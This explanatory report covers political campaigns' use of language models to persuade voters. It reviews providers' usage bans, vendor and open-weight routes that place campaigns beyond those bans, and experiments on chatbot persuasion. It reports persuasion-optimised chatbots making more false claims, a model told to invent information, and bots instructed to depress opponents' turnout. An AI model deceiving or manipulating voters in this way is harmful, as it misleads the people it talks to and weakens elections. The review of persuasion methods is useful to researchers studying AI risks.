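# Political campaigns' use of persuasive language models, and whether AI companies' bans on it can be enforced

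## Campaigns, model providers and the vendors between them

Political campaigns use large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to draft messages, adapt them to particular voters and hold conversations by text message. Providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and sell access to them. Deployers are the campaigns, parties and outside groups that use the models on voters. Providers' usage policies are contract terms that restrict what customers may do with the models, and several prohibit some or all campaign persuasion. OpenAI prohibits "scaled campaign messaging", its term for campaign advocacy generated or distributed at scale, but allows internal campaign work (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026).

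Campaigns contact people to win over undecided or opposed voters (persuasion), to get supporters who might stay at home to vote (mobilisation), and to raise money. One text message can attempt all three, but its success at one is a poor guide to its success at the others. A reminder that gets people to the polls, for example, may not change their preferences.

Campaigns reach voters through television and online advertising, mail, phone calls, door-to-door canvassing, email and text messages. Some also ask supporters to persuade their own friends, a technique called relational organising, which Schneier on Security's *AI and Voter Engagement* traces to Barack Obama's 2008 campaign. Texting has grown as older channels have weakened. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, said that phone banks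 shrank as landlines died out and that people grew wary of opening the door to strangers. He expects every House and Senate campaign to send texts in 2026.

Campaign staff report using AI mostly for work that voters don't see. *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* (2026), published in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, reported on an online survey of 68 campaign professionals. Of these, 77 percent used AI to increase production and 59 percent to draft copy, but only 23 percent used it for voter targeting. Democrats overwhelmingly preferred Anthropic's Claude, and Republicans OpenAI's ChatGPT. The sample is small and self-selected, but the answers indicate which providers' rules are likely to matter.

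### Four ways to get a model

The simplest way for a campaign to use a language model is through a chat subscription. A staff member types a request into ChatGPT or Claude and copies the answer into an email or a speech. In the 2026 cycle, 39 candidates for Congress reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). The model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider receives every request, produces every answer and can link both to an account. But it can't track the text after the staff member copies it, and the chat log doesn't show whether a paragraph ended up in an internal memo or in 200,000 inboxes.

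A subscription is a contract between the provider and the account holder, which may be the campaign or one of its employees. OpenAI has Terms of Use for individuals and a Services Agreement for businesses, and its *Service terms* apply in addition to either.

A campaign with a programmer can use the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, instead of the chat window. A short script can send one request for each voter on a list and collect thousands of finished messages. As with a chat subscription, the provider receives the requests and returns the answers. It may also be able to recognize bulk production from the traffic pattern, such as ten thousand near-identical requests in an hour, but it cannot see what the script does with the output.

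Here the campaign is the business customer. OpenAI's *Business Terms* allow the customer to build the model into its own application and offer that application to "End Users", and they make the usage policies part of the contract. OpenAI's Services Agreement makes the customer "responsible for all activities that occur under its Account", including what end users do through the application, and requires the customer not to let them break the policies. The business agreement of xAI, which provides the Grok models, has a similar structure, in which developers offer a "Bundled Service" to their own end users.

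These clauses matter more when the API customer is a vendor, a company that builds a campaign product on someone else's model. Clients of Convos, an AI texting service, supply candidate biographies, platforms, policies and event details, and the company's AI agent sends a "starter text" and answers voters who write back, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR that across the industry, a human nearly always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over once the recipient replies. These agents can hold thousands of conversations a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

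When a product like this runs on a provider's API, only the vendor can see the whole operation, including the campaign's material, the voters' phone numbers and both sides of every exchange. The campaign sees what the vendor passes on, and the voter sees only a text message. The provider receives the text that goes through the model, but it arrives under the vendor's account, perhaps mixed with other clients' traffic, so the provider may not know which candidate is paying.

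The vendor has a contract with the provider and the campaign has one with the vendor, but the campaign may have none with the provider. The provider's ban can still cover the campaign, since OpenAI's rules apply to all users and not only to official campaigns, according to its *Political Campaigning Restrictions*. In practice, though, the provider can switch off only the vendor's account. OpenAI did this in January 2024 to Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a super PAC, an outside spending group, that supported him, as The Verge reported in *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. An earlier dispute with the Washington company FiscalNote was over how it described two of its products, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*, which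 suggests that the sales pitch, and not the traffic, drew OpenAI's attention.

The super PAC behind the Phillips chatbot reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model, a route that remains available to campaigns. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that training produced). A campaign or its vendor can then run the model on its own or rented machines, leaving the developer with no requests, answers or account to examine. The download may come with a licence that forbids certain uses, but the developer cannot withdraw access and would have to learn of a breach from something other than its own records.

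### How researchers measure persuasion

To know whether a message persuaded people, researchers have to know what those people would have thought without it. They find out by running a randomised experiment, in which they randomly assign people either to receive the message or to join a control group that receives nothing or something irrelevant. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers afterwards.

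Effects on votes are measured in percentage points. If 48 percent of the control group and 50 percent of the treated group back a candidate, the effect is 2 points, or one additional vote for every 50 people treated. The size of the effect depends on who counts as treated. If a campaign texts 1,000 people, 100 of them reply, and the conversation moves those 100 by 5 points, the campaign gains 5 votes. The effect is 5 points among the people who replied, but only half a point among everyone texted. Both figures are correct, but a campaign that pays per text should care about the smaller one.

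Studies that combine several questions usually report their results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. For a yes-or-no choice in which a share *p* says yes, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). In a tied race that is 0.5, so one percentage point equals 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is therefore about 5 points in a close contest. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) uses this conversion.

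Shifts on attitude scales are harder to convert into votes. Suppose people rate a candidate from 0 to 100 and vote for her if their rating is above 50, and a message raises every rating by 5. A voter who goes from 20 to 25 still votes for the opponent, and one who goes from 80 to 85 already supported her. Only people who started just below 50 change their votes, so the same 5-point shift adds 2 percentage points to her vote share if 2 percent of the electorate is in that range, and 10 if 10 percent is.

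In real data, persuasion can shift votes by more than it shifts average attitudes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot argue openly against participants' views on universal basic income. One conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, which is equivalent to about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When they treated one of their questions as a vote on a hypothetical ballot proposal, the shift was 21 percentage points. They counted neutral answers as votes against, so a participant who moved one step from "neutral" to "support" counted as a new vote in favor.

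The setting of an experiment matters at least as much as the unit. In a survey experiment, paid participants read a message or hold a conversation because the study requires it. In a field experiment, people come across the message in ordinary life and can ignore it. Velez and colleagues point out that survey experiments with chatbots measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation takes place, but not how often such conversations would take place.

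Advertisements can appear far more persuasive in surveys than in the field. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, a list of corrections to an article on advertisements that campaigns had tested in surveys, gives one estimate of the gap. It puts the average effect on vote choice at 1.51 points in surveys, based on 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.015 points in the field, a ratio of about 100 to 1. This is one calculation for one medium, so the ratio may not apply to chatbots, but it shows why a survey result is a poor forecast of votes.

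### What campaign contact achieved before language models

Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 existing studies of campaign contact and advertising in American elections, most of them randomised, and added nine of their own. They ran the new studies with Working America, a national canvassing organisation, in 2015 and 2016. Where the data allowed, their averages count only people the campaign reached. The figures below are in percentage points of support.

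| Setting | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| The same, personal contact only, including the new studies | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
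| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 points is about one voter in 800, and the paper's best estimate for general elections is zero. Its explanation is that by the last weeks of a general election, voters have heard the arguments from both sides and most of them choose by party label. Campaign contact seems to work in primaries and ballot measures, where voters don't have that cue. The evidence is firmer for ballot measures. The paper describes the effects in primaries as clear too, but the interval around their average includes zero.

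The effects of early campaign persuasion fade. In late August 2016, Working America's canvassers raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 6 points, but by election day researchers could detect no remaining effect. A campaign that tested its messages only in August would have concluded that they worked.

Poor canvassing probably doesn't explain the lack of effect, because the same organisation moved support by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary and raised turnout by nearly 2 points in North Carolina in 2016. The opponent's replies cannot have cancelled the effect out either, since the other side could not know who was in the control group and would have reached both groups alike. Kalla and Broockman allow for exceptions, chiefly where a candidate holds unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign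 invests heavily in finding the voters who might object to them. They also acknowledge that campaigns might find more effective messages.

Turnout drives raise voting by about 0.2 percentage points on average, and by about 2 points when they use psychological tactics such as social pressure, according to Good Authority, which draws on experiments that the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green collected. A new way of talking to people made a tenfold difference to turnout, which is some reason to think the persuasion figures could change too.

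*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports the fullest test of political advertising under uniform conditions. In 29 weeks between March and November 2016, the researchers showed new samples of Americans that week's presidential campaign advertisements and showed a control group a car insurance advertisement. They ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements, with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved the target candidate's favourability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or a little over 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. Vote choice moved by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero even in a sample of that size. These were survey experiments, and the participants had agreed to watch.

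Coppock and colleagues found little sign that small average effects conceal large effects on particular groups of voters. Attack and promotional advertisements worked about equally well, and so did advertisements shown to Democrats, Republicans and independents, or inside and outside the battleground states. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects several figures but does not overturn the conclusions, and it puts the largest effect of any single advertisement on favourability at 0.43 scale points. These results are evidence against large gains from matching messages to voters, although party and state are crude categories compared with the information a model could use about one person.

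A language model might improve on this record by persuading people better than a mailer or a canvasser does. Or its effect per person might be just as small, but it could make contact so cheap that small effects add up. At one voter persuaded for every 800 contacted, a million contacts would bring 1,250 votes, though the true effect may be zero. How much more persuasion does a campaign gain from a model than from what it could already buy? And can a provider's ban stop a campaign that is determined to use its model, when the provider may see the campaign's own requests, a vendor's traffic with those requests mixed in, or nothing?

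## Survey experiments on conversations with a chatbot

Most of the evidence on how well language models persuade comes from survey experiments in which participants exchange typed messages with one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, reported the largest set of them, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The other large studies follow much the same steps:

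1. Participants sign up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They rate their agreement with a few statements on one political issue, usually from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns each of them at random to a persuasive conversation or to a control group. It can also pick the model and the style of argument at random, so that researchers can compare those too.
3. The model receives written instructions, called a prompt, which name the position it should argue for and often a method of persuasion. Participants must exchange at least two rounds of messages with it and can continue for up to ten. In the 2025 study they averaged seven rounds and nine minutes.
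4. Participants rate the same statements again.
5. The researchers compare the two groups' average final ratings, adjusting for each person's starting view to make the estimate more precise.

The choice of control group changes what the result means. In some studies, control participants chat with a model about a neutral subject such as recycling, so both groups use a chatbot but only one hears a political argument. In others, control participants watch an unrelated video. Some election experiments have no neutral group. Half the participants talk to a bot that backs one candidate, and the other half talk to a bot that backs the rival. The difference between the two halves combines the effects of both bots, so it overstates what one campaign would gain from using its own.

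In most of these studies a "percentage point" is one point on the 0-to-100 attitude scale, not one vote in a hundred.

### How far one conversation moves people

Across everything Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025, a conversation moved attitudes by an average of 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among participants who had initially disagreed. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41 percent further in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written, and the larger GPT-4.5 moved them 52 percent further.

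Those were policy questions. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could change people's minds about candidates, which is harder. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates in a national election, from 0 (wholly for one) to 100 (wholly for the other), before and after talking with a bot that backed one of them. The figures below are the differences in ratings between people who talked to one candidate's bot and people who talked to the rival's.

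| Election | Participants | Gap in preference (0–100 scale) | 95% confidence interval | Gap in stated vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 2,118 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The effects for Canada and Poland come from bots that were allowed to cite facts, but the participant counts also include people who talked to bots with other instructions.

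A campaign would gain less than the table suggests if its opponent had no bot. In the American experiment, the share of participants intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the pro-Harris bot, and Trump's share rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump bot.

Most press coverage reported a larger American figure. Co-author Gabriela Czarnek told Science in Poland that when the conversation dealt with policy, the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward Trump. Science in Poland put the effects at roughly four times those of traditional advertising. David Rand, one of the senior authors, called the American shift "not a huge effect" in Scientific American, though well above what campaign advertisements achieve. The comparison is only approximate because the advertising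 figures come from earlier experiments on other people.

The bots also had instructions to make their own candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the opponent's supporters less likely, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. The encouragement had a small effect in the United States, where supporters who talked to their own candidate's bot were about 2 points more likely to vote than those who talked to the opponent's bot. The discouragement had no detectable effect. In Canada, neither candidate's supporters became significantly more likely to vote, and in Poland only Trzaskowski's did.

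The largest shifts came in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Among 193 people without a strong opinion, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure were 22.7 points more favourable to it afterwards than those who talked to one arguing against it. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points toward "yes" compared with a control group, and strong supporters moved 5.6 points toward "no". The groups were small, but the larger effect on a ballot measure matches what Kalla and Broockman found for ordinary campaigning.

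Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertising in the same experiment. Across two rounds in August and November 2025, 19,145 Americans took part. Seven models argued about a $15 minimum wage or in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants, and they almost never refused. The outcome was the share of people who took the chatbot's side, which gives higher numbers than an attitude scale. On tuition, a video of a human advocate raised support by 13.5 points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers took its effect from an earlier study and reweighted it to fit the new sample. On that basis, the video raised support by 5.9 points and the chatbots by 13.6.

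An earlier experiment that Kalla and Le ran with other colleagues, using an older Claude model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so the newer models may have become more persuasive than humans. People also spent more time with the chatbots than with the video, which lasted 30 to 60 seconds. The median conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The later experiment did not measure the effect per minute of attention or per dollar, which a campaign would want to know when choosing between the two.

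In the November round, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7 percent of participants, compared with 15.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5, 14.7 percent for Google's Gemini 3 and 11.8 percent for xAI's Grok 4. The margins of error on these pooled figures overlap, but Claude also came first and Grok last, or close to it, in the August round with older models.

### AI against human persuaders

Campaigns that text voters already have people who can reply, so the useful comparison is between a chatbot and a skilled human in the same chat window. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on ten British policy questions in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a model. The paper reports 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, including those in a final experiment on charitable giving.

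The researchers tried hard to find people who could persuade better than the AI. They began with 132 ordinary Prolific workers, then ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 others and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Finally, the researchers recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. For the AI side, they used several commercial models and prompted each to supply facts and evidence.

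| Human persuaders | Effect against a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could question it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about half as many factual claims again per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which is too little to distinguish from chance. (The last row of the table measures them against the AI's score in the coaching experiment. Measured in the same way, their gap before coaching was 6.0 points.)

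None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average once the researchers allowed for chance. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

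This result may matter more to campaigns than the headline victory. A text message to a voter is usually much shorter than 294 words, so a campaign's texting agent would probably resemble the slowed-down AI. If so, it would persuade about as well as a coached champion debater, and far better than the volunteers most campaigns can find. The contest also handicapped the humans by disabling copying and pasting, which the researchers did to keep out AI-written replies. Staff texting voters for a real campaign could paste in prepared answers.

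### Information as the mechanism

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues varied several factors that researchers thought might make a chatbot persuasive: the model's size, its training, its knowledge of the listener, and its rhetorical technique.

Larger models were moderately more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. But among commercial models, which providers adjust further after the initial training (a stage called post-training), the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, although the two were thought to be the same size. That difference is larger than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

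The researchers also tried training for persuasion directly. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will shift the listener's views. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points of persuasion for open-weight models and about 0.6 for commercial ones. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive past conversations had no measurable effect, and giving the chatbot personal data about the listener added less than half a point.

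The prompt is the part of a chatbot that a campaign can most easily change. The study compared eight prompts, including ones that told the model to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or use deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. The most effective prompt told the model to supply facts and evidence, and it produced a 10.6-point shift, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing and moral appeals were less effective than that basic prompt.

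The researchers therefore proposed that chatbots persuade through information density, the number of factual claims they fit into a conversation. Any checkable claim counts, whether or not it is true. Among the eight prompts, those that produced more claims also produced larger shifts, at about 0.3 points per additional claim. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across all the study's conditions, and for 75 percent among commercial models.

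The 2026 contest supports the idea. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and once the researchers controlled for it, the AIs had no detectable advantage over humans. But each extra claim adds less as the number grows. At 0.3 points per claim, 25 extra claims should have given the full-speed AI a 7.5-point lead over the slowed version, but its lead was only 4.2 points. The researchers fitted the relation on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 claims to 20 adds as much as going from 20 to 40.

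Slowing the AI down did not isolate the effect of its claims, because it also made the messages shorter and delayed them. Participants' ratings help a little to separate these effects. Their ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment or feeling understood. When the researchers included both word count and number of claims in the same analysis, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion.

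Lin and colleagues forbade some bots to use facts. This cut the gap between the two bots from 10.0 points to about 4 in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland.

The benchmark by Chen and colleagues is the main evidence against the theory. They reused the information prompt from the 2025 study word for word in their first round and found no overall advantage over a plain request to persuade. The results varied by model:

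| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The paper concludes that the information prompt helps Claude and Grok and harms GPT. The evidence of harm is stronger. GPT's losses were large in both rounds, while the gains for Claude and Grok were all smaller than the standard error of the difference, so they could easily be noise.

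Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations on the models' use of ten strategies. The prominence of sources, evidence and numbers had no association with attitude change. Calls to action, such as urging someone to phone their state representative, had the strongest positive association, and GPT-5 used them unusually often under the plain prompt. Arguing with the participant's position was associated with smaller shifts. The paper acknowledges that these associations don't establish causation. A chatbot may well suggest phoning a representative because the participant already agrees, and argue because the participant is resisting.

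Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict with earlier work. They tested different models, and the ban on facts in the *Nature* study may have badly weakened its chatbots in general, which would exaggerate how much facts matter. The two sides may also have measured different things, since one rated the prominence of evidence from 1 to 5 and the other counted claims. A model may already make many claims without being asked. Conversations in the benchmark were also shorter. Its chatbots typically wrote around 600 to 750 words per conversation, while the AI in the 2026 contest wrote nearly 300 per reply.

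The number of claims seems to be part of what makes these conversations persuasive, since it predicts the results for humans as well as for models. But telling a model to use more facts is not a reliable way to persuade people. With GPT-5, a campaign that copied the best-known prompt in the literature would have lost almost half its effect.

### The cost in accuracy

In the 2025 study, an automated fact-checker built on GPT-4o with web search scored the accuracy of 466,769 chatbot claims from 0 to 100. It rated 81 percent of them as more accurate than not. On a sample of the claims, its scores agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers.

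The share of accurate claims fell as persuasion rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue by providing information, 62 percent of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. For GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments, the figures were 56 and 70 percent. The newer GPT-4o was much more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. GPT-4.5 also made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older.

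The researchers then picked out the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, based on the chatbot, prompt and training used. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among those who had initially disagreed. The chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent across the study. Rand described a similar result in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), saying that the most optimised model "shifted opposition voters" by 25 percentage points. These voters had disagreed with a policy statement and moved along an attitude scale, but had not switched parties.

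False claims don't seem to be what makes chatbots persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told one model to invent information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it did not become more persuasive. Rand suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more claims runs out of true ones and starts to fabricate. If so, a campaign could keep most of the persuasive effect by checking its bot's claims, though the bot would be slower or less talkative.

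Audiences can't be relied on to notice false claims. In the 2026 contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

In the *Nature* study, the pro-Trump bot made less accurate statements than the pro-Harris bot. The researchers found the same asymmetry when they had 12 other models write opening replies. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

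The fact-checking behind this finding is open to some doubt. A model from the company Perplexity scored whole passages, and the published examples show that it sometimes gave opinions low scores as if they were factual errors. It gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's transparency, citing the text's subjectivity, and 0 to one praising Trump's integrity. But about 800 Democrats and Republicans reviewed 80 of its verdicts, and on average they agreed with each one. The model's ratings of news articles also tracked those of professional fact-checkers.

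### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform and nuclear disarmament. After a conversation with a chatbot, participants could open the petition site and enter their name and email address. Only those who finished the process counted as having signed.

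A persuasive chat raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat in the first experiment, and by 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment also gave an additional 4.9 percent of their bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. These are large effects, though signing a petition takes little effort.

The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing was close to zero in both experiments. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for the petition, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. A prompt that let the model choose freely among all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

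That correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds because it rests on 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other. With eight points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. All eight strategies also worked about equally well at getting people to sign, which left little variation to explain. A clearer finding is that opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A bot built to win over opponents may therefore be a poor choice for rallying supporters.

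A different kind of information did raise donations in the 2026 contest between Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional fundraisers. Both tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and Claude used facts about what a single donation achieves. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised giving by 21 pence per person, and the fundraisers raised it by less than 7 pence.

### How long the effects last

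The early follow-ups were encouraging for would-be persuaders. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

Lin and colleagues reported that about a third of the effect on Americans' candidate preference remained after more than a month, but the figure depends on how they calculated it. They found that each point of immediate change in a person's preference predicted 0.34 points of change at follow-up. A simpler comparison of the two groups at follow-up put the remaining effect at 26 percent of the original, which was too small to distinguish from zero in a sample that had also shrunk by 16 percent. The researchers defend their method with simulations showing that the simpler comparison often misses real effects when most of the original effect has faded, but they acknowledge that their method is correlational. The study is therefore consistent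 with a lasting effect on preference but doesn't firmly establish one.

The 2026 contest had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted 2,782 participants five to ten months after their policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

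Conversations close to election day would therefore help a campaign much more than earlier ones. If 40 percent of an effect remains after one month and 14 percent after ten, a 10-point shift in early October would shrink to about 4 points by election day, and the same shift the previous January would shrink to about 1.4. The effect of Working America's canvassing in Ohio faded similarly. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but these experiments tested only single conversations.

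### Paid attention and absent opponents

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part and was paid for it. Participants in the 2025 study could have stopped after two rounds without losing their fee but went on for seven on average, which shows that they didn't find the conversation tedious. Voters might still ignore a text from an unknown number. The median policy conversation in the 2026 contest lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues say such engagement may be difficult to obtain outside a paid survey.

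The people who would reply to a campaign's bot may also differ from those who wouldn't. A referee of the *Nature* study raised this concern in the review file, published under Rand (2025), *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. The study's exploratory analysis gives it some support, since the bots in Canada had larger effects on participants who already trusted AI. A campaign might then do well among the voters who answer and reach few of the others. Rand told reporters that the effects were enough to sway a significant proportion of voting decisions, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025), but the referee doubted that a shift of 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale would mean much in a national election full of competing messages.

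Participants might also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Those in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The ten-month follow-up is evidence against this as the full explanation, since politeness toward a researcher should not last that long, but politeness may still have inflated the immediate figures.

Each participant heard a chatbot argue one side of a question, with no one arguing the other, and gave an answer within minutes. In a contested race, the opposing campaign can use the same models, and voters also hear from television, friends and their party. The 2.9-point American gap is between people who heard only the chatbot arguing for Harris and people who heard only the one arguing for Trump. Someone who talked to both might end up about where she began, but none of the five studies tested that.

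## Experiments on written messages and microtargeting

Letters, emails and online advertisements, unlike chatbot conversations, don't require voters to reply. Campaigns have long tried to make these one-way messages more effective by fitting them to their readers. This is usually called "targeting", a term that covers three different practices.

The oldest form of microtargeting is choosing whom to contact. A campaign starts from a list of registered voters, estimates who might change their minds or stay at home, and spends its money on those people. It can do this with ordinary statistics, without a language model.

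In microtargeting, a campaign chooses which of several finished messages to send each person. It might send one about rents to tenants and one about property tax to homeowners. Language models make these messages cheaper to write because they can turn one draft into twenty versions within minutes.

Personalisation means writing a separate message for each voter. The campaign gives a model what it knows about a voter, and the model writes the text. No campaign could employ enough human writers to do this for a million voters. Many researchers also call personalisation "microtargeting", so a paper's title doesn't reliably show which practice the paper tested.

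### What one message achieves

Early experiments tested whether text written by a language model persuades people at all. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites two of them. Bai and colleagues (2023) found that models could persuade people on political issues, and Goldstein and colleagues (2024) found that models could write convincing propaganda.

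Hackenburg and other co-authors then compared single messages from 24 models of different sizes in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (2025). The gains from using a larger model diminished quickly, according to the summary in *LLMs4All* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The comparison only went up to Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, as Chen and colleagues point out, so it is weak evidence about the models that campaigns use now. But size also brought only modest gains in the later experiments on conversation, so a campaign that only wants short written messages may lose little by using a small, cheap model.

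In their conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also had some people read a 200-word message instead of talking with a model. Judging by the reported gap in effect between reading and talking, the messages by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 each shifted readers' views by about 7 points.

### When matching messages to people pays

Microtargeting helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose an electorate has two groups of equal size, and a campaign has two messages, A and B. The numbers below are invented and give the shift in support, in points.

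| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First case:** everyone gets A | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Everyone gets B | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Each group gets its better message | 5 (A) | 4 (B) | 4.5 |
| **Second case:** everyone gets A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Everyone gets B | 4 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| Each group gets its better message | 5 (A) | 3.5 (B) | 4.25 |

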